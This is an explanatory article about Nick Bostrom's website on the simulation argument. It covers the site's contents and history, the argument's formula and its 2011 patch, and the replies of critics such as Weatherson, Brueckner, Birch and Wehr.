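# Simulation-argument.com: Nick Bostrom's collection on the simulation argument

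## What the website holds, how it is curated and what influence it has had

Since December 2001, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the website Simulation-argument.com to collect the debate over his paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?". The site contains the paper, replies and criticisms, his answers to some of them, a list of frequently asked questions, recorded talks, background reading on computing and superintelligence, and a catalogue of films and novels about simulated worlds. Bostrom was the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 until 2024, and many people know him better for his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

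Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach a posthuman stage, the point at which a civilisation has most of the technology that known physics allows, including vast computing power.
2. Almost no civilisations that get that far run ancestor-simulations, meaning simulations of their own past, or variations on it, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.
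3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

The argument behind the list is that if a fair share of civilisations reach the posthuman stage, and a fair share of those run ancestor-simulations, then simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else. In that case, a person who cannot tell whether he is simulated should expect that he is.

The simulation argument is the claim that at least one of the three alternatives holds, while the simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. One can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, for instance if one thinks that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they can run such simulations. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a figure, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He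 also remarks that people who hear the argument often accept it immediately and find it obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one it is.

### From a mailing list to a journal

Bostrom worked out the argument while he was a lecturer at Yale. As he tells it in the FAQ, he had tried a rudimentary version on colleagues during conference coffee breaks for a couple of years, and they would call it kind of interesting and move on. One evening, walking to the gym, he saw that he could make it rigorous. He had the essential structure by the end of the workout and went to his office to write it up.

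Some early public discussion of the simulation argument survives in the archive of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The economist Robin Hanson was asking there how a person should behave if the world might be a simulation. Bostrom answered him on 13 March 2001, in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), with the three alternatives, already close to their final wording. The first version of Hanson's *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) is dated the next day. When another list member objected that nobody could *show* such a thing, Bostrom replied on 15 March with the address of a draft on his homepage. He suggested that anyone who wanted numbers read "negligible" as 1 percent and "approaching one" as 99 percent. The draft was still circulating in July, when Chris Hibbert, in *Re: Fwd: effing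 the ineffable* (2001), found the argument plausible but saw no reason in it to change our behaviour.

The website followed on 1 December 2001. In *New website* (2001), Bostrom told the Extropians list that he had just finished the paper, that they had already discussed a "leaked" earlier version, and that the paper now had its own site with a few related resources. The quotation marks around "leaked" are his; he had posted a draft's address to the list himself in March. Also on 1 December, in *The Simulation Argument* (2001), he announced the paper on the Everything list and admitted that it had existed in "half-baked form" for much too long.

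A draft from that autumn is still on the site. Bostrom (2001) dates the original version of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* to May 2001 and the revision to November, so the file he linked in March must have been earlier than the "original". In the draft's abstract, he rejects what he calls "the transhumanist dogma", that humanity has a good chance of reaching the posthuman stage and simulating its ancestors, unless we are simulated ourselves. The published abstract has "belief" instead of "dogma", but the sentence is otherwise the same. "Dogma" was a jab at the people on the mailing list. Bostrom may have changed it only because readers of a philosophy journal had no such dogma to give up, since the abstract on his homepage still has "naïve transhumanist dogma" in it.

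A more important revision concerns the argument's last step, from "almost everyone like us is simulated" to "we are probably simulated". Bostrom covers this step with a sentence and a footnote in the draft, but gives it a section in the published paper, with an analogy from genetics and an argument from betting. Brian Weatherson, the first critic to answer him in print, attacked this step.

New Scientist covered the argument in July 2002, before the *Philosophical Quarterly* published Bostrom's paper in April 2003. The article, *Life's a sim and then you're deleted* (Brooks, 2002), sent readers to the website for the text and reported that Bostrom had submitted the paper to the journal *Mind*.

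### What is on the site

The best record of the site's early years is a copy that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saved on 4 December 2008. In that copy, *The Simulation Argument* opens with a line from *Hamlet* and two endorsements, both of which Bostrom plays down. In one, David Pearce calls it perhaps the first interesting argument for a Creator in 2000 years, which Bostrom labels an "exaggerated compliment". Both endorsements were still on the page in 2026, and Bostrom was again apologising there that he could not usually answer individual inquiries.

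The paper is at the top of both versions of the site, free to read as a web page or a PDF. Bostrom also wrote popular versions for readers who want the reasoning without the formula. The fullest is *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2003), a newspaper article written for the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in the month the second *Matrix* film came out. The 2008 page also includes a two-page piece he wrote for *New Scientist*, beside which he asks people to read the original paper instead if at all possible.

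The scholarly commentary is the main part of the collection. In 2008 it had twelve entries, two of which were Bostrom's replies to Weatherson and Anthony Brueckner. The standard varied. Alongside papers from the *Philosophical Quarterly* and *Analysis*, Bostrom listed a student's master's thesis, a computer science student's theological slides and a 79-slide presentation by the philosopher Barry Dainton, which he warned might be hard to follow without the talk. The 2026 list has about twenty entries. One addition, *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, by Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, repairs a flaw in the original paper. Another, a physics paper by Silas Beane and colleagues, examines what traces a simulation might leave in cosmic rays. In a third, Preston Greene warns that looking for such traces could lead a simulation's creators to shut it down. Other additions include David Chalmers's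 book *Reality+* and Bostrom's "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", on norms that superintelligent machines might have to respect.

Some papers on the list apply the simulation argument to theology. One uses it to develop new versions of the cosmological and design arguments for God. Two more, one by Dainton and one by Dustin Crummett, use simulations to address the problem of why a good God would permit natural evils such as earthquakes and malaria. Dainton suggests that such evils may not be natural, and may instead come from the free choices of whoever runs the simulation. Bostrom, however, writes in the FAQ that simulators would be natural beings under the laws of their own world, and that the hypothesis neither implies nor excludes a God of the traditional kind.

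The FAQ had 16 questions in 2008 and has 19 in version 2.0, dated 2025. Bostrom does most of his current arguing there. Some answers defend the argument's logic, for instance against the objection that a simulated person could not trust the evidence on which it rests. Others deal with feasibility, infinite universes and proposed physical tests, and in these he responds to recent work, including a 2025 paper by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza on the energy that a simulation would need. His practical advice is to brush your teeth, get enough sleep, and be kind to people and animals. In answer to the question "What if one is Elon Musk?", Bostrom says that simulators might take more interest in famous people than in ordinary ones, which would give the famous an extra reason to suspect that they are simulated.

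The background reading mainly supports one premise, that a technologically mature civilisation would have enough computing power to run ancestor-simulations. It includes Eric Drexler's books on molecular machinery, Seth Lloyd's paper on the ultimate physical limits to computation, and Bostrom's own *Superintelligence*. One of the later additions is a 130-page report by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg on what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. The 2003 paper draws directly on some of these works, and takes from Drexler a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. The selection is one-sided, since the paper also assumes that a computer running the right processes would be conscious, whatever it is made of, and none of the 2008 background readings is a case against this. Visitors who doubt the assumption will find the commentaries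 more helpful, because Dainton argues there that we might be living simulated lives even if computers cannot sustain consciousness.

Talks and fiction make up the rest. The 2026 page links to Bostrom's conversations with Joe Rogan, Lex Fridman and the physicist Sean Carroll, and to a clip headed "Explained by Elon Musk". The fiction list includes *The Matrix*, Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* and Rainer Werner Fassbinder's television film *Welt am Draht* (1973). Newer series such as *Pantheon* and an episode of *Atlanta* have since been added.

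### A collection kept by one of the disputants

In 2008 the commentaries ran roughly from oldest to newest, with Hanson's paper first. By 2026 Bostrom had reversed the order, putting Hanson last, but he had not updated the cross-references. His note on Brueckner's article still refers to a reply "below", though the reply now appears above it, and the note on the reply has the matching error. The slip is trivial, but it fits a site that Bostrom updates only occasionally, as does the page's newsletter form, which offers "(rare) updates".

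Some of the 2008 entries seem to have gone, including the thesis, both sets of slides and Chalmers's essay "The Matrix as Metaphysics", which *Reality+* replaces well enough. None of these is a serious attack on the argument, and the removals look like routine tidying. The site still includes Weatherson and Brueckner, the two critics Bostrom answered in journals.

The notes need more careful reading, because Bostrom often ends them with his own reply. In 2008 four of the twelve commentaries carried their authors' abstracts and the other eight a short note by Bostrom, who argued back only in the notes on his exchanges with Weatherson and Brueckner. By 2026 he regularly included his rebuttal in the description. After describing what Beane and colleagues propose, he explains why he thinks even the earliest simulators would use shortcuts that leave none of the traces they suggest looking for.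 Crawford concludes that something must be wrong with the simulation argument's whole pattern of reasoning, and Bostrom offers a different conclusion under which the pattern survives. His note on a paper about "selective scepticism" is a single sentence referring readers to question 4 of the FAQ, where he argues that an objection of this type fails. He links to the critics' own texts nearly everywhere, so readers can check his account.

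Bostrom does not use the notes simply to promote the simulation hypothesis, though. The newest paper on the list argues that civilisations avoid running simulations because doing so is dangerous, which would make the second alternative true. This is compatible with the simulation argument, but Bostrom objects that a tiny fraction of exceptions would be enough for most people like us to be simulated. Weatherson, on the other hand, accepts that simulated people outnumber the rest, and Bostrom replies in his note that he sees no grounds yet for ruling out any of the three alternatives. In the entry for the *Patch* paper, he also announces "a newly discovered bug" in his original argument.

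In 2008, Bostrom listed "Pigs in Cyberspace", a 1993 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec in the magazine *Extropy*, among the background readings and noted that he had since found in it "a clear premonition of the simulation argument". The 2001 draft gives some support to this timing, since it cites two of Moravec's books for estimates of computing power but not the essay. The essay is still on the 2026 list, apparently without the remark, and Bostrom doesn't mention Moravec when he explains in the FAQ how he came up with the argument. The archived page is therefore useful to readers interested in who thought of it first.

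It is harder to assess what the collection leaves out, but some omissions are clear. Besnard wrote a manuscript called "Refutations of the Simulation Argument" in 2004. In 2008 the site did not list it among the commentaries, though it did list the master's thesis. Bostrom now cites the manuscript in the FAQ, in the answer that rejects it. Vazza's paper also seems to appear only in the FAQ. Sean Carroll published an objection in 2016 that the site does not seem to include, although it has his conversation with Bostrom. These omissions all favour Bostrom, but the list also seems to omit a supportive manuscript by Teruji Thomas, held on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. It gives a new argument that we are probably simulated, designed to escape some objections to Bostrom's. Inattention explains this pattern at least as well as bias does. Either way, the site presents Bostrom's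 side completely but is a poor place to judge whether the critics have been answered.

### Readers, citations and publicity

The site, the paper and the argument have differed in influence, and the evidence is thinnest for the site. The University of Oxford's *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, from about 2013, reports around 1,200 unique visitors a day, or some 440,000 a year if returning readers are counted again each day. That figure is more than a decade old, and Oxford had good reason to choose a flattering one, because the document is a submission to Britain's national research assessment, in which universities argue for the public effects of their work. Published references to the site are firmer evidence that people used it to find the paper. New Scientist printed its address in 2002, and the online *New York Times* review of a play linked to it in 2012.

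Journals provide a fair amount of evidence of the paper's influence. The *Philosophical Quarterly* and *Analysis* published critics' articles and Bostrom's replies, and *Analysis* later published the repair to the argument. In physics, Oxford reports that Beane and colleagues named Bostrom as an inspiration for their proposed test. In astronomy, *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a long review of possible signs of alien technology, devotes a section to the simulation hypothesis and cites the 2003 paper at the start of that section. These are examples, not a citation count. They show that specialists in several fields know the paper, but not how much it matters to philosophers who do not work on such questions.

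The argument itself has had the widest influence, mostly through people who did not need the site. Oxford reports that Ivo Jansch, a Dutch businessman, founded a wiki about it in 2006 that had drawn nearly 200,000 visits. The argument also partly inspired the play *World of Wires* (2012), which the director Jay Scheib made after someone at an earlier show asked whether he knew Bostrom's work. The hero of Christopher Brookmyre's novel *Bedlam* (2013) worries about the argument after finding his mind inside a computer game. Both works have since been added to the site's list of fiction, which therefore now includes works that the argument influenced.

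Tierney (2007), in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, introduced the argument to readers of the *New York Times* on 14 August 2007. He quoted Bostrom's "gut feeling" that there is a 20 percent chance we are simulated, a kind of estimate Bostrom now prefers not to give. Tierney thought the chance was higher, maybe more than 50 percent. According to PopMatters' *Lead Us Not Into Speculation, Nor Excessive Computation*, the European press had covered the argument for years, but it became widely known in the United States only with this column, and the television host Keith Olbermann soon discussed it on MSNBC. Hanson, in *Strangeness Heuristic*, counted more than 300 comments on the related *Times* blog by the next day and found the commenters more sceptical than the bloggers who wrote about the argument.

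Elon Musk drew further attention to the idea in 2016, when he put the chance that we live in "base reality" at one in billions. He reasons from the progress of video games, which he says will eventually be indistinguishable from reality. On 12 September 2019, Bostrom spent much of an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast discussing the subject. Rogan kept returning to a "fourth option", that we might live before anyone has built a simulation. The website's FAQ now includes Bostrom's answer, with a time stamp for the episode.

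Much of this publicity has been for the simulation hypothesis. Brooks reported in 2002 that Bostrom thought the probability that you are living in a simulation was "close to unity", but the paper makes that claim only if the first two alternatives are false. Oxford's own summary makes the same mistake by crediting Bostrom with arguments that we are "almost certainly" simulated, though a later paragraph sets out the three alternatives correctly. Vidal and colleagues attribute the hypothesis to Bostrom in their main text and put the three-way version in a footnote. More than twenty years after publication, Al-Sibai, in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, still introduced him as the person who proposed that we may all be living in a simulation. Bostrom is partly to blame, because he gave his 2003 newspaper article the subtitle "Why the Probability that You Are Living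 in a Matrix is Quite High", although he says in the text that the argument does not show which alternative is true.

Opinion polling also measures belief that we live in a simulation rather than acceptance of Bostrom's argument. In a commercial survey that CivicScience ran from April 2019 to February 2026, 15 percent of respondents thought it somewhat likely that we live in a simulation and 7 percent thought it very likely. Someone who fully accepted the argument, but expected humanity to die out before it could build computers capable of such simulations, would have been among the other 78 percent.

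## Bostrom's argument, its formula and its repair

Bostrom's three alternatives follow from two assumptions and a little arithmetic. He assumes that a computer could be conscious, and that a posthuman civilisation would have the resources to run enormous numbers of ancestor-simulations. He then uses a separate principle about rational belief to get from the share of people who are simulated to your credence, or degree of belief, that you are one of them.

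### Could a simulated person be conscious?

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom assumes substrate-independence, the view that consciousness depends on the structure of a system's processes and not on its material, so silicon could support it as well as brain tissue. He needs only a modest version of this view, that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the computational structure of a human brain in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He does not need to assume that every program that behaves like a person is conscious. Bostrom grants that neurotransmitters and growth factors matter to thought, but on this view they affect experience only by affecting the brain's computations.

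Without this assumption the argument fails. The paper's second alternative concerns whether civilisations are *interested* in running ancestor-simulations. If computers could never be conscious, many civilisations might survive and be interested, yet nobody would live in a simulation, and all three alternatives would be false. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this problem with a looser conclusion. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), he argues that either we are probably simulated or there is some "sim blocker", his term for anything that prevents large numbers of conscious, humanlike simulations. Bostrom's first two alternatives are sim blockers, and so is the impossibility of conscious programs.

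Another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), takes that last blocker seriously. In *Simulation Scenarios*, he finds the usual reasons for believing in substrate-independence poor. He speculates that experience depends on electrical oscillations in neurons, which a program could represent without having any. Chalmers replies that the parts of a running computer really affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the pattern of the oscillations as well as describe it. He also imagines artificial parts gradually replacing a person's neurons. He doubts that the person would report experience fading, and thinks such replacements may happen in the coming decades. Such reports might not settle much, since anyone who doubts that the artificial parts support consciousness will doubt the reports too. Chalmers allows that the biological view is a serious possibility.

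### How much computing an ancestor-simulation needs

Bostrom gives two estimates of the brain's processing power. Scaling up from the retina, whose workings researchers have copied in hardware, gives about 10^14 operations per second. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17. He multiplies this range by 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds a year to get 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the entire mental history of humankind. The multiplication is slightly wrong, as his figures give about 10^34 to 10^37.

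The slip does not affect the argument. Bostrom cites Robert Bradbury's estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the corrected upper figure, such a machine would need less than a ten-thousandth of a second to simulate every human life so far. A posthuman civilisation could build many of these machines, and physics may allow faster ones. Seth Lloyd calculated a theoretical limit of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer.

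These figures cover brains but not the world around them. Bostrom accepts that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics, but argues that simulators would need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They could omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior and store distant galaxies in highly compressed form. *Why Make a Matrix?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the example of the book in the reader's hands. The simulation has to include its appearance, weight and texture, but can leave out its atoms until somebody looks at it under a microscope.

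Computers are an exception, because they turn unobserved microscopic events into results that people can check. The simulators might therefore have to model our computers down to single logic elements, which would take little extra computing power. If somebody noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. The brain also needs less detail than one might expect. Bostrom said that perhaps a thousand numbers would describe a synapse well enough, in reply to Sean Carroll's suggestion that simulating a brain might take almost as many atoms as the brain contains (Carroll, in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*). The copy only has to be indistinguishable from the original from the inside, and need not predict what any particular person will do.

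### The formula

The core of the argument is a fraction, f_sim, which is the share of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations. Bostrom builds it from these quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain some individuals who are interested and can afford it.
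- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

An average civilisation has H unsimulated people. It also produces, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I ancestor-simulations, each of which repeats its history and so contains another H people. H therefore appears in every term and cancels, which leaves:

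f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that half of all civilisations reach the posthuman stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a million. Then f_P × f_I × N_I is 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 5,000. There are 5,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so f_sim is 5,000/5,001, or about 0.9998.

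If N_I is a million, simulated people are a minority only if f_P × f_I is below one in a million, which requires at least one of the two fractions to be below one in a thousand. Bostrom's computing estimates suggest that N_I could be far larger than a million, so the fractions would have to be smaller still. Therefore either almost no civilisations become posthuman, or almost none of those that do are interested in running ancestor simulations, or f_sim is close to 1. More than one of these can be true.

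If almost no civilisations become posthuman, Bostrom sees no reason to expect ours to be an exception. He thinks the most likely cause would be extinction through some dangerous technology, but a species might also stay near our level for a very long time, or its civilisation might collapse permanently.

A near-universal lack of interest is harder to explain, because it has to hold for individuals as well as governments. If the reason were moral, every advanced civilisation would have to come to think ancestor-simulations immoral and also stop its wealthy dissenters from running them. Posthumans might instead lose the desire to run them. Simulating the past might have no scientific value for them, and they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain directly. If we ever run ancestor-simulations ourselves, we will have strong evidence against both explanations, and Bostrom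 says we would then have to conclude that we are simulated.

### From a fraction to a credence

Even if you knew that almost everyone like you is simulated, you would need a further premise to conclude that you probably are too. Bostrom supplies one, which he calls a bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether your own experiences are more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then your credence that you are simulated should be x.

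The principle is easiest to accept if everyone concerned has exactly the same experiences as you. Bostrom thinks it also holds if they are merely human and differ from one another as people ordinarily do. To show this, he imagines a genetic sequence that x percent of the population carry in their "junk" DNA, with no effect on anything they could observe. Someone who has not been tested should be x percent confident of carrying it, even though the carriers all have different minds and lives. He argues that being simulated is like carrying the sequence, provided we cannot predict any difference between simulated and unsimulated experience.

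Bostrom also defends the principle with a betting argument. If almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, almost everyone wins. He adds that as the simulated share rises from 98 percent to 99.9 percent and on towards 100, it would be strange if your credence that you are simulated did not approach certainty, since at 100 percent you could deduce it. Some philosophers, including Weatherson, still reject the principle.

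Bostrom answers Joe Rogan's "fourth option", that we might live before anyone has built a simulation, in the same way. People inside simulations cannot tell which generation they belong to either. If everyone in our position guessed that they came early, nearly all of them would be wrong.

The reasoning resembles the doomsday argument, which purports to show that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think. In the interview with Carroll, Bostrom explains it with two possible totals for all the humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose the smaller total is 10 percent likely on ordinary evidence. You are roughly the 100 billionth human. If you count as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, you were a thousand times more likely to get that place under the smaller total, so the probability of the smaller total rises to about 99 percent.

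Bostrom doubts that the doomsday argument is sound, and he argues that the simulation argument needs a weaker premise. The doomsday argument requires you to reason as if you were a random draw from all of human history, even though you know you live in the early twenty-first century. The simulation argument's bland indifference principle applies only when you have no information about which group you belong to, and nobody knows a comparable fact that shows whether they are in a simulation.

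### The error of 2011

The published formula contained a mistake that no commentator had noticed when Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported it eight years later in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. H cancels only if the civilisations that run simulations have, on average, as many people before the posthuman stage as the civilisations that do not. If the simulating civilisations reach that stage quickly, their simulations contain few people, and the unsimulated people of the slower civilisations can outnumber the simulated people.

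In a hypothetical world with just two civilisations, one dies out after 10^12 people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after only 10^9 lives and runs 10 ancestor-simulations. Half of all civilisations run simulations, with 10 simulations each, so the formula puts the fraction of people who are simulated at 5/6, or 83 percent. But the simulations contain only 10^10 people, against slightly more than 10^12 outside them, so the true fraction is about 1 percent. All three alternatives are false here, because half of the civilisations become posthuman, every posthuman civilisation runs simulations, and hardly anyone is simulated.

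The first patch relies on N_I being large. If the second civilisation runs a million simulations instead of 10, they contain 10^15 people, and about 99.9 percent of everyone is simulated, even though the doomed civilisation still has a thousand times as many unsimulated people as the other. Bostrom and Kulczycki therefore add the assumption that the two kinds of civilisation do not differ in average population by an astronomically large factor, and they give a million as an example of a permissible factor. If simulating civilisations have about 100 billion people before the posthuman stage, the others would need more than 10^17 to exceed that factor. At a steady population of 20 billion, this would take some 100 million years, which they consider ample time for a species like ours to die out or become posthuman.

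Their other patch uses what we know about our place in history. They define a person's "computer age birth rank" by how close their birth was to the creation of the first processor to run at 1 MHz. The person born nearest to that date has rank 1, the next nearest has rank 2, and so on. Suppose your rank is one billion. Any history with such a processor and enough births contains exactly one person of that rank, whether it lasts for a thousand years or a hundred million. The probability that you are simulated then depends on how many of these histories are simulated, and the size of their populations no longer matters. In the example with 10 simulations, if the doomed civilisation also built such a processor, 10 of the 12 people with your rank are simulated, which gives the same 83 percent as the original formula.

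This patch works only if you have no other evidence that you are unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give a hypothetical example of such evidence. Suppose we had reason to think that every simulating civilisation starts running simulations within a year of its first 1 MHz processor, and shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants fall more than a few years behind that schedule. Our first 1 MHz processor is decades old, so we would then have evidence that we are not simulated. They say they know of no actual evidence of this kind.

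Both patches assume that the number of people is finite. In an infinite universe with infinitely many people both inside and outside simulations, the fraction is undefined. In the FAQ, Bostrom proposes calculating the fraction within a sphere centered on the computer that runs our simulation in the bottom level of reality, then finding the value it approaches as the sphere expands.

### Wehr's objections to the patches

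R. Dustin Wehr tried to write the patches out in formal logic. In the draft *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) claims to have found one error in the first patch and two in the second.

The error in the first patch is real. Bostrom and Kulczycki say that they allow the populations to differ by a factor of up to a million, but the proof in their appendix uses another limit, the number of simulations *divided* by a million. With this limit, about 9,900 simulations per simulating civilisation are enough. With the limit that they describe, Wehr proves that the number must exceed

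d × k3 × (k1 + k2 + k1 × k2) + k3

Here d is the permitted difference in population, and k1, k2 and k3 are the odds representing "very likely", "extremely small" and "almost certainly" in the three alternatives. Bostrom and Kulczycki's example uses odds of 99 to 1 for each, and with d at a million, the argument requires about 0.99 trillion simulations. Wehr also proves that no smaller number would be enough.

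On Bostrom's estimates, one planet-sized computer could run a trillion ancestor-simulations in about six months, even at the corrected upper figure for a single history. The problem is that such a high threshold changes the meaning of the second alternative. A civilisation that ran a billion ancestor-simulations would not have run a "significant number", so the alternative could be true in a universe full of simulated people. Wehr complains that the argument sounds impressive because readers take "significant number" to mean something modest, when it has to be nearly a million times larger than an "astronomically large factor".

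Wehr's first objection to the birth-rank patch is weaker. Bostrom and Kulczycki require that a substantial fraction of simulating histories contain someone in your position. Wehr answers that this fraction must be substantial compared with the same fraction for the other histories. But the fraction for the other histories cannot be more than 1, so a fraction that is substantial in itself is also substantial compared with it.

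Wehr's other objection to this patch is stronger. Besides your birth rank, you know that you live on a single planet with thermonuclear weapons. If civilisations like that usually destroy themselves, few survive to simulate their past, so evidence that we are in danger is some evidence that we are not simulated. But a large number of simulations can outweigh that evidence. If only one such civilisation in 10,000 survives and runs a million ancestor-simulations, the simulated people with your rank outnumber the unsimulated ones by 100 to 1.

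Wehr's own simplest version needs only 200 simulations. Suppose that most posthuman civilisations run at least that many, and that people in our position are no more common in the civilisations that run fewer. Then either humanity has at least a 99 percent chance of being destroyed before the posthuman stage, or you are more likely than not to be simulated. The draft's plain-English statements of this result reverse the comparison about people in our position, but the theorem behind them states it correctly. Wehr regards the corrected arguments as sound but much less impressive than the originals. He suspects that most posthuman civilisations would run fewer than 200 simulations, because many people would find running them deeply unethical and because cheap computing does not reduce the effort of designing the first convincing one.

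Neither Bostrom nor Kulczycki seems to have replied in print. Wehr mentions that one of them privately suggested setting d to 1, which lowers the requirement to 990,000 simulations if the odds stay at 99 to 1. The draft is not among the commentaries listed on Bostrom's website, and the FAQ cites the 2011 paper without mentioning the draft. Teruji Thomas, when presenting his own argument, also refers readers to the 2003 paper and the 2011 correction.

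### How likely the simulation hypothesis is

This arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide one's credence among the alternatives. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide it "roughly evenly", or about a third each if one ignores the overlap. Two years later, in *Why Make a Matrix?*, he suggested that "something like 20%" would be reasonable for the simulation hypothesis, without explaining why this was lower than a third. This is the source of the figure usually attributed to him, and it predates the *New York Times* column by two years.

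Chalmers has also given a figure of 20 percent, which Bostrom, on the 2008 version of his site, credits to an audio interview dated 22 May 2007. Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, quotes a higher figure from Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022), "at least 25 percent or so". Schwitzgebel's own credence is between 0.1 and 1 percent, which he still considers high enough to worry about. Chalmers argues that even a sceptic should find it hard to go much lower. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance that conscious simulations are possible, and an independent 10 percent chance that anyone creates many of them, should give a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

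Carroll later asked Bostrom whether we were probably in a simulation. Bostrom declined to answer, and said the three alternatives need not each get exactly a third of the probability, since one might deserve "the lion's share". In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom keeps to his unquantified "substantial probability" because he sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three. He thinks many, if not all, people who find one of them obvious are overconfident.

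## The critics' cases and Bostrom's replies

Apart from Wehr, few of Bostrom's critics dispute his arithmetic. Most question what a person may conclude from it or whether its inputs are reliable.

### Does the fraction fix your credence?

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, accepts nearly all of Bostrom's argument, including that simulated people will probably come to far outnumber humans, but denies that this obliges you to think you are one of them. Bostrom's indifference principle needs a general rule that your credence in having a property should match the share of people who have it. Weatherson tries four versions of this rule and finds none of them adequate.

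The rule fails if it covers every property, because you may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that you do. A narrower version covers only properties you are unsure whether you have. Weatherson's counterexample to this version is a woman who stubs her toe while rocking in a chair, drinking vodka, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings. Probably no other human has had quite that experience. He defines a "suman" as either a human who has had it or a simulated person who has not. Hardly anyone has had it, so the sumans are almost exactly the simulated people. If more than 90 percent of people are simulated, more than 85 percent are sumans. The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated or whether she is a suman. Under the rule, she should therefore be over 90 percent confident that she is simulated and over 85 percent confident that she is a suman. Only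 a simulated person who has *not* had the experience is both, so she must be at least 75 percent confident that she never had it, even though she knows she did.

Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule can achieve the obvious repair, which is to ban contrived properties like being a suman, because one can just as well define "human" and "simulated" in terms of "suman" and its opposite.

Weatherson's last version applies the rule only to what you should believe before you consider your evidence. He finds this reasonable, but it helps Bostrom only if none of your evidence bears on whether you are simulated. Weatherson sees no reason to accept that. On some theories of perception, seeing a dagger gives you different evidence from a simulated person's experience of a simulated dagger, even if the two feel identical. He also suspects a fallacy, because having no reason to think that your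 evidence favours one side is not a reason to think it favours neither.

In a later blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson (2004) compares the simulated person to a drunk. After four martinis, you may not notice that you can no longer walk safely down steep steps. It doesn't follow that after two, when you still can, you are unable to tell that you can. Similarly, simulated people might be unable to tell that they are simulated, while material people can simply see that they are material.

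Bostrom replied to Weatherson's 2003 paper in 2005. On his website, he summarises his reply as arguing that Weatherson misread the indifference principle and never dealt with the DNA and betting arguments for it. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, notes that Bostrom agrees with Weatherson in the reply that the principle is reasonable only for credences you hold before taking your evidence into account.

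This resolves the stubbed-toe case, because the woman's memory of it is evidence about whether she is a suman. The two philosophers still disagree about what evidence is. If your evidence is only how things seem to you, a simulated person can have the same evidence as you, and Bostrom's principle looks right. If it includes the objects you actually see, material people have evidence that simulated people lack. Bostrom's betting argument still shows a drawback of Weatherson's view, since most people who followed that view in a mostly simulated world would be wrong. In the comments under his post, Weatherson accepts that if we are simulations, "all bets are off". No experiment could settle the disagreement, because it depends on which theory of evidence is correct.

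Bostrom's argument would also be weaker if simulated experience differed from ours in some predictable way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs that simulate a world would produce much poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours, and that we can't assume anyone would try to produce rich ones. He may be right about simulations in general, but Bostrom counts only ancestor-simulations, which imitate a history like ours, and his second alternative already covers the possibility that almost nobody wants to make them.

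Anthony Brueckner raised a narrower objection in a 2008 article. He argued that simulated people could not add to the simulated population by running their own simulations, because a simulated person only seems to build a computer, just as a brain in a vat would only seem to build another brain in a vat. Bostrom replied that dreaming about a program doesn't run it, whereas a simulated computer does carry out its computations, as virtual machines on ordinary computers do. Given substrate-independence, which Brueckner did not challenge, those computations could be conscious. Bostrom is right about this, and in any case unsimulated civilisations could run all the simulations the argument needs. In the same reply he wrote, "I believe that we are probably not simulated", which is more definite than anything he says in the FAQ.

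### Evidence gathered inside a simulation

Birch points out that Bostrom trusts some of our evidence and not the rest. Bostrom relies on what science tells us about the limits of computing to show that posthumans could run huge numbers of simulations. But to apply the indifference principle, he has to suppose that you have no good evidence that you are made of flesh and blood, or even that you have two real hands. Birch says you surely know about your hands at least as well as you know about the physical limits of computers.

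Bostrom answers in the FAQ by considering two cases. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computing is sound, and it follows as before that at least one of the three alternatives is true. If we are simulated, he says, the third alternative is true, so at least one still holds.

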